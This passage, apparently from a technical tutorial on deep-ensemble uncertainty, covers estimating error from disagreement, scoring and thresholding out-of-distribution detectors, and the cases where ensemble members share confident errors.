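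A few dozen labels are enough to detect a gap this large. Suppose the owner labels 50 random inputs and rejects the naive estimate if one member gets eight or more wrong. This would happen about 4% of the time if the true error were 8%, and about 95% of the time if it were 25%. Labelling only inputs on which the two members agree is more efficient, because those inputs contain the shared errors. The members would be wrong on about 4% of them if the naive estimate were right, and on about 23% in the example. If the owner labels 30 of these inputs and rejects the estimate at four or more errors, the chances of rejection are about 4% and 94%.

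Detecting smaller gaps takes far more labels. Telling an error of 12% from one of 8% with the same reliability takes about 600 random labels, and measuring an error near 25% to within three points takes about 800. If the data come in groups, such as patients or cameras, the owner should spread the labels over many groups, since errors within a group tend to occur together.

Once the owner has measured the error, the disagreement rate is useful for monitoring. A clear rise is a reason to label a new sample. The owner should also label one occasionally when the rate is steady, because new errors shared by the ensemble members can leave the rate unchanged.

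## Flagging inputs from unfamiliar classes

The disagreement rate estimates how many predictions in a dataset are wrong, but it doesn't help a system decide how to handle an individual input. If inputs might belong to no known class, the system needs a novelty alarm, which computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. When the score is above the threshold, the system declines to answer or passes the input to a person.

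### Building the alarm

The score should be higher for inputs from unfamiliar classes than for those from familiar ones. An ensemble provides several candidate scores. In the table, $z_{m,k}$ is member $m$'s logit for class $k$.

| Score | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the largest averaged probability | $1 - \max_k \bar p_k$ | The ensemble has no clear favourite |
| Total uncertainty | $H[\bar p]$ | The averaged probability spreads over many classes |
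| Average entropy | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H[p_m]$ | The members are individually unsure |
| Disagreement | $H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H[p_m]$ | The members' predictions conflict |
| Averaged energy | $-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \log\sum_k e^{z_{m,k}}$ | The members' logits are small |

Energy depends on the overall size of the logits, which the softmax function discards. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, but the energies are −2.4 and −12.4. Familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits and so lower energy. The developer has to save each member's logits to compute energy, because their size can't be recovered from the averaged probabilities.

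To set the threshold, the developer computes the score on familiar inputs that no member trained on and picks the value that 95% of the scores fall below. A small validation set makes the threshold imprecise. With 1,000 inputs, the share of familiar inputs flagged later will usually be between 3.6% and 6.4%, even without any shift. With 200, the range is about 2% to 8%.

The developer then tests the alarm on near-OOD and far-OOD sets. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides a benchmark for this that later work often reuses. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show specific objects, and the far sets contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Similar content does not always make a set harder to detect. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the largest predicted probability had a higher AUROC on the near sets (0.803) than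 on the far ones (0.778). For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how hard they were to detect, so the near sets are harder by construction.

They also took precautions that apply to any home-made test. They removed over 1,200 Tiny ImageNet images whose classes overlapped with CIFAR's, and left out datasets with artifacts that make detection trivial. They tuned each detector's settings on unfamiliar classes that don't appear in the test, because a detector tuned on the test classes will score better on them than on other new classes.

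### False alarms when novelty is rare

Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel, and the detector's threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs and misses 30% of novel ones. The detector then flags 495 familiar inputs and 70 novel ones. Only about 12% of the flagged inputs are novel, so a person has to check about eight for each novel one they find. The system still assigns the other 30 novel inputs to known classes.

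In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is novel, the detector catches a share $r$ of them, and a share $f$ of familiar inputs raises an alarm, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Catching more novel inputs would only slightly raise the share of alarms that are real. A detector that caught all 100 novel inputs with the same 5% false alarm rate would raise 595 alarms, and 17% of them would be real. With 70 novel inputs still caught, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.7% for half the alarms to be real. If 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs were novel instead of 100, 61% of the original detector's alarms would be real.

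The usual 95% threshold is therefore too lenient for many uses. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of 3.1 million industrial images, ranks detectors by their errors at a 99% threshold instead. It concludes that error rates are still too high for practical use on both near and far images.

### Disagreement against total uncertainty

Disagreement between ensemble members seems a natural score for novelty, since the members should agree on familiar inputs and diverge on unfamiliar ones. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this with five ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The nine unfamiliar datasets ranged from other ImageNet classes to medical images and random noise. The table gives AUROC across all nine and for two of them separately.

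| Score | Mean of nine sets | Similar ImageNet classes (near) | iNaturalist (plants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 0.860 | 0.782 | 0.896 |
| Single network, energy | 0.886 | 0.760 | 0.908 |
| Ensemble, largest probability | 0.867 | 0.793 | 0.900 |
| Ensemble, total uncertainty | 0.882 | 0.797 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble, average entropy | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.917 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 0.835 | 0.779 | 0.820 |
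| Ensemble, averaged energy | 0.902 | 0.776 | 0.924 |

On average, disagreement among five networks detected unfamiliar classes less well than the entropy of a single network. Total uncertainty did better, but average entropy, which leaves out disagreement, did equally well. Averaged energy was the best score overall, though not on the near out-of-distribution set.

Ensemble members can disagree strongly only if each is confident. On most of the unfamiliar images, every member was unsure, so there could be little disagreement. For example, suppose two members both assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to the two possible classes for a novel input. Their disagreement is zero and their total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. On a familiar input, one member gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.60. Disagreement is now 0.097 nats and total uncertainty is 0.533 nats. Total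 uncertainty correctly ranks the novel input higher, while disagreement ranks it lower.

The exception was ImageNet-O, where disagreement was the best score. Its makers selected images that a trained ResNet classified confidently. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the ensemble members were individually confident on these images, which made their disagreements easier to detect. Disagreement may therefore catch some of the inputs that the other scores are most likely to miss.

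Xia and Bouganis have a simpler explanation for why ensembles detect unfamiliar classes better than single networks. Each member, with its score and threshold, classifies inputs as familiar or unfamiliar. Members make different errors, so averaging their scores cancels some of these errors, just as averaging class probabilities does in ordinary classification. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) supports this. Three networks with similar accuracy on familiar images differed widely in FPR95, and ensembling made detection both better and more stable. A developer who tests only one network may therefore get an unusually good or bad result.

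Some newer results favour disagreement. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) trained an ensemble of five on records of intensive-care patients and used newborns as the unfamiliar group. Disagreement had an AUROC of 0.752, against 0.701 for the largest probability, but the test covered only one ensemble and one pair of patient groups. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) also describes disagreement as the more informative score for an ensemble of pretrained image models, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar. It reports that average disagreement was 3.2 times as high on the unfamiliar images. Such ratios can mislead because they ignore how widely the scores vary within each group. In the intensive-care test, a variance-based score had a higher ratio than disagreement (2.7 against 2.3), but its AUROC was no higher.

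*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) and *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) both found that entropy-based disagreement detected unfamiliar data best among several epistemic measures. These results don't contradict Xia and Bouganis, because the comparisons were with other epistemic measures. For an image classifier with many classes, total uncertainty or averaged energy is the safer default. A developer can also compute disagreement from the same predictions and test it.

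### Ensembles against feature-based detectors

Feature-based detectors ignore the predicted probabilities. They look at the features, the list of numbers that a network computes just before its logits, and measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. The best-known version uses the Mahalanobis distance. With $f(x)$ as the features, $\mu_c$ as the average features of class $c$ in the training data, and $\Sigma$ as a covariance matrix shared by all classes, the score is

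$$\min_c \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix makes a given distance count for more in directions where familiar inputs vary little. Other detectors measure the distance to the nearest training examples, or combine features with logits, as ViM does. ASH takes a different route and modifies the features before computing an energy score. Zhang and colleagues applied all of these to single networks, with the following AUROCs:

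| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

No detector was best on every dataset. ASH was the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, most methods improved far detection much more than near detection. Training with AugMix, the augmentation method that also helped calibration, raised ASH's near AUROC to 0.822, the highest in the study. Recalibrating with temperature scaling also helped slightly, raising the AUROC of the largest predicted probability on ImageNet from 0.760 to 0.771 on near sets and from 0.852 to 0.876 on far sets.

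These results don't include a deep ensemble. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) reports deep ensemble results for CIFAR-10, using the same test sets and three training runs per method. Zhang and colleagues use FPR95 to mean the share of familiar images that the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of unfamiliar ones.

| Method | Accuracy | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 |
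|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 95.7% | 0.880 | 66.3% | 0.933 | 38.3% |
| SWAG | 95.4% | 0.900 | 44.7% | 0.942 | 22.1% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 96.6% | 0.911 | 40.4% | 0.946 | 19.5% |
| Perturb and Correct | 95.6% | 0.916 | 33.1% | 0.951 | 18.2% |

On CIFAR-10 the ensemble detected unfamiliar images clearly better than the feature-based detector, and only Quint's method did better than the ensemble. That method randomly changes the weights in one hidden layer of a trained network, then refits the next layer so that the outputs on familiar data barely change. Repeating this gives many members from one network. The method adds at most about 100 seconds to a training run of 8,010 seconds, whereas an ensemble needs a full run for every member. Running the members takes about as long with either method.

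Even the best method here had to flag a third of familiar images to catch 95% of the near ones.

Results differ on ImageNet. For a pretrained vision transformer, Quint reports near and far AUROCs of 0.788 and 0.926 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.765 and 0.879 for Perturb and Correct, and 0.735 and 0.860 for the largest probability. Mahalanobis distance was one of the weakest detectors on Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet ResNet-50, so the performance of feature-based detectors depends heavily on the network. Quint did not test a deep ensemble on ImageNet. In Xia and Bouganis's experiments, averaging five networks raised AUROC by about 0.02, while Mahalanobis distance leads the largest probability by 0.05 to 0.07 on the transformer. The networks differ, but an ensemble that uses only probabilities would probably not close that gap.

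A better probability-based score might detect unfamiliar classes as well as ViM. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports results for a single ImageNet network on the same five unfamiliar sets. The average AUROC was 0.903 for ViM, 0.902 for GEN (a generalised entropy that needs only the predicted probabilities) and 0.861 for the largest probability. On SSB-hard, the hardest near set for most detectors, GEN scored 0.806, the largest probability 0.769 and ViM 0.765.

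Evidence suggests that feature-based detectors work better in specialised fields. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a collection of medical imaging benchmarks, found that they substantially outperformed detectors that use class predictions, on average. *ICONIC-444* found the same tendency on industrial photographs and attributes it to the images' uniformity, which gives the features a more regular structure. Other methods work better on scenes as varied as ImageNet's.

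A developer who already has an ensemble can combine it with a better detection score. Xia and Bouganis expect that averaging any such score over the members would bring a similar gain, and *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduces averaging rules for several types of detector.

### What pretraining changed

Until 2021, detecting CIFAR-10 images with a network trained on CIFAR-100 was a standard example of a hard near-OOD task, with a best AUROC of about 0.85. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) raised this to 0.96 in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using a single network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger image collection, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

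| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Largest probability, AUROC | Mahalanobis, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller ResNet | 87.0% | 0.812 | 0.817 |
| Larger ResNet | 91.6% | 0.837 | 0.901 |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 0.919 | 0.955 |
| ResNet and transformer hybrid | 91.7% | 0.921 | 0.962 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 0.813 | 0.888 |

Accuracy doesn't explain the improvement, since the larger ResNet and the transformer were about equally accurate. Pretraining with labels helped. When Fort and colleagues stopped fine-tuning the ordinary transformer early, at 88.7% accuracy, it still reached 0.931 with Mahalanobis distance, compared with 0.888 for the transformer pretrained without labels.

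ImageNet-21k's labels cover thousands of categories, including many kinds of dogs, birds, ships and trucks, so the pretrained network had probably seen CIFAR-10's classes before, even though they were new to the fine-tuned classifier. The gain may be smaller for classes that pretraining didn't cover. On the bacterial DNA test, where the pretraining data had no labels, the same approach raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.77.

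Fort and colleagues estimated human performance by doing the CIFAR task themselves and scored an AUROC of 0.96, though their task was easier because they only had to remember CIFAR-10's ten classes. They also showed that one labelled image per unfamiliar class raised a model's AUROC to 0.987, and ten raised it to 0.995. This approach suits developers who know which new classes to expect, such as a newly discovered species, but the results don't show how well it would detect classes nobody anticipated.

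For CIFAR-10 classifiers, Fort and colleagues' single pretrained hybrid network detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.985. Quint's ensemble of five smaller networks without pretraining averaged 0.911 across CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The test sets differ slightly, but pretraining appears to improve detection much more than ensembling does. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that a linear classifier on DINOv2, a large image model pretrained without labels, beat a network trained on ImageNet in every detection test they ran.

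### Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty

If disagreement measured only lack of knowledge and average entropy measured only ambiguity, a developer could use disagreement to flag novel inputs and average entropy to flag ambiguous ones. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested whether any method separates the two kinds of uncertainty this way. They implemented 19 methods and evaluated them on 13 tasks, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

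The two estimates rose and fell together for all 12 methods that produce several predictions per input, including deep ensembles. Their rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods on CIFAR-10. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also under-represented in ImageNet's training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. The rest comes from the formulas, so a developer can't assume that disagreement is unaffected by an input's ambiguity.

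They also found that the best method depends on the task:

| Task on ImageNet | Which methods did well |
|---|---|
| Telling mildly corrupted images from clean ones | Mahalanobis distance, which had trained on the same corruptions |
| Matching how much human annotators disagree on a label | Almost all methods were similar, with rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 |
| Identifying wrong answers | Evidential methods, which train one network to output a distribution over probabilities, though they were less accurate classifiers |
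| Declining the least certain inputs | Nearly all methods, including an ordinary single network |
| Giving calibrated confidence | Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation, both of which use validation data |

Mahalanobis distance lost its advantage when the corruption was slightly more severe than in training. Among the methods that produce several predictions, a shallow ensemble, which has one shared network and several output layers, was best at telling corrupted from clean images. But it did no better than a single network when Mucsányi and colleagues used the disagreement among its predictions instead of its best-performing score. This agrees with Xia and Bouganis, who studied a different task.

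Nine of the 13 tasks ranked the methods substantially differently on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so Quint's CIFAR-10 ranking may not hold for larger problems.

Mucsányi and colleagues test detectors on corrupted images of known classes, so a detector is rewarded for flagging a slightly blurred dog. A detector of unfamiliar classes should not flag that image, so a score that does well on their test could raise many false alarms in use. Their most promising idea for separating the two kinds of uncertainty is to combine unrelated scores. Mahalanobis distance was uncorrelated with human annotators' disagreement, and its rank correlation with the uncertainty of an ordinary single network was only 0.15.

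### Signs that an alarm is failing

An ensemble can do well on far-OOD inputs and poorly on near-OOD inputs, and an average over many test sets can hide this. Quint's ensemble flagged 19% of familiar images when set to catch 95% of far-OOD images, but 40% when set to catch 95% of near-OOD images. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a trade-off in which simple scores based on the network's outputs are competitive on near-OOD sets but poor on far-OOD sets, while Mahalanobis distance does poorly on near-OOD sets. Developers can build a near-OOD test from their own data by training an ensemble without a few of the known classes and checking whether it flags inputs from those classes.

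Zhang and colleagues repeated their ImageNet tests, counting corrupted images, drawings and other restyled images, and newly collected photographs of known classes as familiar. Near AUROC fell by more than 0.10 for most detectors. For the detector that uses the largest predicted probability, near AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608 and far AUROC from 0.852 to 0.723. In the earlier example, if a new camera pushes 20% of familiar inputs above the threshold instead of 5%, the 9,900 familiar inputs raise 1,980 alarms. Even if the detector still catches 70 novel inputs, they make up only about 3% of all alarms. Developers can measure the increase in false alarms by applying the original threshold to blurred or darkened images of known classes. In use, a sudden rise in alarms could come from new classes or a dirty lens, so someone has to look at a sample of the flagged inputs.

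A threshold on total uncertainty can flag ambiguous inputs from familiar classes. A smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7 may get a probability of 0.5 for each, which gives an entropy of 0.693. A letter "I" that the ensemble reads as a 1 with 0.95 confidence may have an entropy of only 0.199. Any threshold that flags the letter also flags the digit. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that tuning can't fix this, because a classifier's uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose among the known classes, not whether the input belongs to any of them. They find that larger models, more data and explicit estimates of epistemic uncertainty don't fix it either.

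Feature-based detectors have a similar problem because familiar inputs can lie far from the training data and unfamiliar ones can lie close to it. In *OpenMIBOOD*, a classifier of surgical instruments placed most images from an unfamiliar surgical dataset near its own "grasper" class. Reading a sample of the false alarms shows how many come from ambiguity, but finding missed novel inputs requires checking unflagged inputs.

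## When every member is confidently wrong

An ensemble's uncertainty scores fail most completely on inputs where all its members confidently predict the same wrong answer. The members' average squared error equals the variance among their predictions plus the squared error of the averaged prediction. The variance can be computed without labels, but measuring the second part, which is the error the members share, requires a label. If two members predict 10 and 14, their variance is 4 whether the true value is 12 or 30. If it is 12, the variance accounts for all of their average squared error. If it is 30, their average squared error is 328, and the variance accounts for only 4 of it.

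### Extrapolation far from the training data

Many classifiers are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that these networks become arbitrarily confident as inputs move away from the data.

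The proof multiplies an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, which moves it outward in a straight line. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the line crosses only finitely many boundaries and finally enters a region that it never leaves. In that region the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Its probability is

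$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\alpha (v_l - v_{k^*}) \cdot x + a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

As $\alpha$ grows, every exponent falls without limit and the probability approaches 1. With two classes and no constants, if the leading logit is ahead by 0.5 at $\alpha = 1$, confidence is 0.62 there, 0.993 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 20$. With a temperature of 2, the network still reaches each of these values, but at twice the distance. The theorem holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have identical $v_k$ in the final region.

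Hein and colleagues checked the prediction by scaling up images of random noise until each network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Real images have a limited range of pixel values, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But after they moved the scaled noise back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

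Ordinary unfamiliar photographs produce less extreme confidence. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on CIFAR-100. The MNIST network's average confidence was 0.46 on noise but 0.82 on handwritten letters. Saturation can't explain this difference, because letters look much more like digits than noise does. Networks can be confident both close to the training data and far from it, for different reasons.

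Hein and colleagues tested single networks, but the theorem applies to each member of an ensemble separately. Far enough from the training data, each member gives nearly all its probability to one class. The ensemble's averaged probabilities then become the share of members choosing each class, and its disagreement becomes the entropy of those shares. If five members choose five different classes, the ensemble's confidence is 0.2 and its disagreement is 1.61 nats. If all five choose the same class, its confidence is 1 and disagreement is zero.

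If five members each predicted one of ten classes independently and uniformly at random, they would all agree on one input in 10,000. But the predictions of members trained on the same data are correlated. If each member has an 80% chance of predicting one particular class for an input, all five predict it 33% of the time, and at 90% they do so 59% of the time. An ensemble's protection against shared errors therefore depends on how strongly the training data push every member towards the same answer.

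Regression ensembles are less prone to this problem. Beyond the last boundary between linear regions, each ReLU member extrapolates in a straight line, so the gap between two members' predictions eventually grows with distance unless their slopes match.

### The same data and the same architecture

Each member learns whatever features predict the labels in the training set. Different starting weights don't change which features those are, so a misleading cue such as the background in Waterbirds images can affect every member.

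A shared architecture can have the same effect. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) studied networks that make predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as sensors on a road network. These networks use message passing, in which each layer updates a node's representation by combining it with those of its neighbours. On the PEMS benchmark, they estimated traffic speeds at unlabelled points from the speeds at labelled ones.

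| Method on PEMS | NLL | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Same mean and variance for every point | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant guess, but its NLL was much worse because its variances were far too small. On geometric average, the constant guess gave the true speeds about 2.8 times as much probability density as the ensemble did. Each member was overconfident, and disagreement between members should have widened the ensemble's intervals where labels were sparse. Instead, its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at the labelled points. The Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain further from labelled points, had the best score. PEMS suits it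 well, since speeds vary smoothly along roads and there are no other informative inputs.

PEMS was the worst case. On six other datasets the ensembles mostly beat both the constant guess and single networks, but only slightly. Vieira and colleagues found that ensembling raised the likelihood of the test labels by less than 1% for classification and typically by about 5% for regression, compared with about 20% in well-known computer vision results. For regression, they also tried keeping the ensemble's average prediction but replacing its variance with that of one randomly chosen member. On two of the three regression datasets the NLL barely changed, so the improvement came from better point predictions and hardly at all from disagreement among members.

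The members had learned nearly the same function, although their weights differed. Averaging their weights into one network generally gave worse results than a single member, which suggests that the weights were far apart. The members also continued to agree under shift. In one test, the researchers trained on nodes whose neighbours had few links among themselves and tested on the most tightly linked parts of the graph. On the regression dataset, the share of variance that the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36, but the ensemble still raised the likelihood by less than 3% over a single network.

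Vieira and colleagues trace part of this agreement to message passing, which makes predictions similar at neighbouring nodes. They measure smoothness by the Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared differences between the predictions at each pair of linked nodes. If every member fits the labelled nodes exactly, then

$$V \le \frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

Here $V$ is the variance among members' predictions, summed over all nodes, and $\rho$ is an upper limit on the predictions' average energy. $E_{\min}$ is the lowest possible energy for predictions that fit the labels, and $\lambda$ is larger when the graph connects the unlabelled nodes well to the labelled ones.

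Suppose three sensors stand in a row on a road, with measured speeds of 50 and 54 at the ends and none in the middle. The smoothest prediction for the middle sensor is 52, which gives $E_{\min} = 2^2 + 2^2 = 8$, and in this graph $\lambda = 2$. If the members' average energy is 10, the variance of their predictions is at most 1 and their average prediction is within 1 of 52. If a jam has cut the true speed in the middle to 20, all the members are wrong by about 32, and their disagreement does not reveal the error.

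This explains only part of the result. Message passing favours smooth predictions, but training can offset that. The bound also doesn't explain why the Bayesian graph network did so much better than the ensemble on PEMS. It does fit the largest gain in the study, about 14%, which came from a dataset where linked nodes tend to differ.

Epistemic uncertainty should also shrink as data accumulate, but disagreement among the members of a graph ensemble may not. *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth* (2026) compared ordinary ensembles of ten with ensembles whose members trained on resampled versions of the graph. On simulated graphs of increasing size, disagreement shrank only in the ensembles trained on resampled graphs.

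### Holding the members' own uncertainty fixed

Image classifiers disagree much more than graph networks do, and their disagreement usually rises under shift. Abe and colleagues asked whether that rise adds anything to the uncertainty that each member already reports. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ by

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability. The ensemble's uncertainty is then exactly the members' average uncertainty plus their variance:

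$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m) + \text{Var}$$

If one member gives class A a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.05, the members' average uncertainty is 0.095, their variance is 0.405 and the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.5.

If disagreement detects unfamiliar data independently, then among inputs with the same average member uncertainty, the shifted ones should show more variance. Abe and colleagues tested this as follows:

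1. For every familiar and shifted test input, compute the members' average uncertainty and their variance.
2. For each of the two datasets, fit a smooth curve that gives the expected variance at each level of average uncertainty.
3. Compute the difference between the areas under the two curves, as a percentage of the familiar one.
4. Pool the inputs, deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes and repeat the calculation. Do this 100 times to see how often chance alone produces so large a difference.

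The test covered ensembles of ten CIFAR-10 architectures and three ImageNet ones. The shifted data were CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10, ImageNetV2, and corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Unadjusted variance was higher on shifted data, but at a fixed level of average uncertainty, the curves for familiar and shifted data almost coincided. The differences were mostly a few percent or less, or statistically insignificant, and the entropy-based measure of disagreement gave the same result.

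Average variance can rise under dataset shift even when the variance at each level of difficulty stays the same. Suppose easy inputs have an average variance of 0.01 and hard ones 0.10, whichever dataset they come from. If 10% of familiar inputs and 50% of shifted inputs are hard, average variance nearly triples, from 0.019 to 0.055.

On familiar data, confident ensemble members mostly agree because they are mostly right. If the curves coincide, they agree about as much on shifted data, even though they are wrong more often there.

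Abe and colleagues contrast this with exact Bayesian inference. They fitted a Gaussian process to 25 points between 0 and 5, with known noise at each point, and compared its uncertainty there with its uncertainty between −5 and 0. For points with equal noise, the uncertainty due to missing data was much higher outside the training range. They conclude that users shouldn't treat ensemble members as true samples from a Bayesian posterior.

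This comparison is somewhat unfair to ensembles. The noise in the Gaussian process example does not depend on how much data the model has seen, whereas a classifier's own uncertainty often rises on unfamiliar inputs. Holding that uncertainty fixed therefore removes some sensitivity to shift. The experiment shows that disagreement adds little to the members' average uncertainty, not that disagreement is uninformative.

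The evidence also covers only image classifiers and shifts that keep the original classes, and most of the natural shifts were mild. One architecture, DenseNet-169, had considerably higher variance on images with the strongest Gaussian noise, even at equal average uncertainty, but such exceptions didn't recur consistently across models or datasets.

The variance does track the benefit of averaging, since for the Brier score it equals the ensemble's improvement over its average member. Abe and colleagues compared this improvement, image by image, with the improvement from replacing a ResNet-18 with a network four times as wide. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, so a larger network also tends to do better on images where the members disagree strongly.

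### Larger members disagree less

If disagreement reflects what a larger network would change, it should shrink as the members grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, by Andreas Kirsch, starts with a case where this must happen, in which each member is the average of many networks. If the individual networks' probabilities for a class have a standard deviation of 0.2, averages of 16 networks have a standard deviation of 0.05. As each average includes more networks, the disagreement between averages approaches zero.

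The individual networks still differ as much as before. Their total disagreement is the sum of the disagreement between groups and the disagreement within them. Larger groups reduce the first and increase the second by the same amount. A user who sees only the group averages can't measure the disagreement within groups.

Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, divided in different ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, their disagreement about images of house numbers, which the networks had not been trained on, fell towards zero. It also became slightly worse at separating those images from CIFAR-10 images.

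Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act internally like an average of many smaller ones. In ensembles of ten simple networks trained on MNIST, widening the members left accuracy stable but reduced their disagreement on digits, ambiguous digits and photographs of clothing. Kirsch also extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide network by masking its weights, and they disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. This supports the idea but doesn't prove it, and Kirsch notes that other mechanisms could explain the drop in disagreement.

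Dern and colleagues study random-feature regression, in which each member has $D$ fixed random features and trains only the weights that combine them. When $D$ exceeds the number of training examples $N$ and there is little or no regularisation, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance among members is therefore the expected squared difference between a member and the infinitely wide model. It doesn't include the infinitely wide model's own error, which the members share.

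When the random features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance at an input $x$ is

$$\text{Var}(x) = r^2(x)\,\frac{\lVert h_\infty \rVert^2}{D - N - 1}$$

where $r^2(x)$ is the uncertainty that a Gaussian process would report and $\lVert h_\infty \rVert$ measures the size of the infinitely wide model. Disagreement is then a legitimate measure of missing data, up to a scale factor. But the factor depends on the size of the members. With 100 training examples, going from 200 features to 2,000 cuts the variance about 19-fold, though the members have learned from exactly the same data.

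For features like those of real networks, even the proportionality can fail. Dern and colleagues show that the variance may depend on $x$ in other ways, and in an experiment with ReLU features and six training points, the variance differed substantially from the Gaussian process's uncertainty. The theory also doesn't account for deep networks learning their features, so it can suggest what disagreement may mean but doesn't prove anything about a particular ensemble.

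### Why disagreement can still be useful

Several results in earlier sections seem to contradict this. Disagreement among CIFAR-10 networks rose nearly fivefold under severe corruption, and disagreement was the best score for recognising unfamiliar images chosen because they fool networks. Ensembles also had better NLL and Brier scores than their members under most shifts.

These results are compatible with Abe and colleagues' finding because they concern average disagreement, without adjustment for the members' own uncertainty. Shift makes more inputs hard, so members become less sure and disagree more. Their average uncertainty usually rises in much the same way, which fits the earlier result that average entropy detected unfamiliar classes as well as total uncertainty did. The better scores come from averaging, which removes the part of the error that members don't share.

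Abe and colleagues did not test unknown classes. On the images chosen to fool networks, members may be confident while choosing different classes. Their disagreement is valuable there, but a developer can't assume that members will usually disagree when they are confidently wrong.

Shrinking disagreement doesn't necessarily harm detection either. On MNIST, Kirsch's wider networks disagreed less but separated digits from clothing slightly better. Ranking depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same if disagreement shrinks in the same proportion on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. However, Kirsch cites work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which widening the networks significantly worsened detection on CIFAR-10. Even when the ranking holds, a developer who enlarges the members has to reset any fixed threshold because the scores have shrunk.

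### Tests to run before trusting disagreement

The near-OOD test described earlier, which leaves some known classes out of training, can also reveal shared error. For example, members trained without trucks might all label them as cars. The developer can measure this as the share of held-out inputs on which every member chooses the same class with a confidence of at least 0.9. With ten classes held out two at a time, the test takes five ensembles, or 25 training runs if each ensemble has five members. For numerical targets, the developer can instead hold out a range of some input feature, as Vieira and colleagues did with the density of links. Held-out classes come from the same cameras and collection process as the training data, so a good result doesn't show how the ensemble would behave if either changed.

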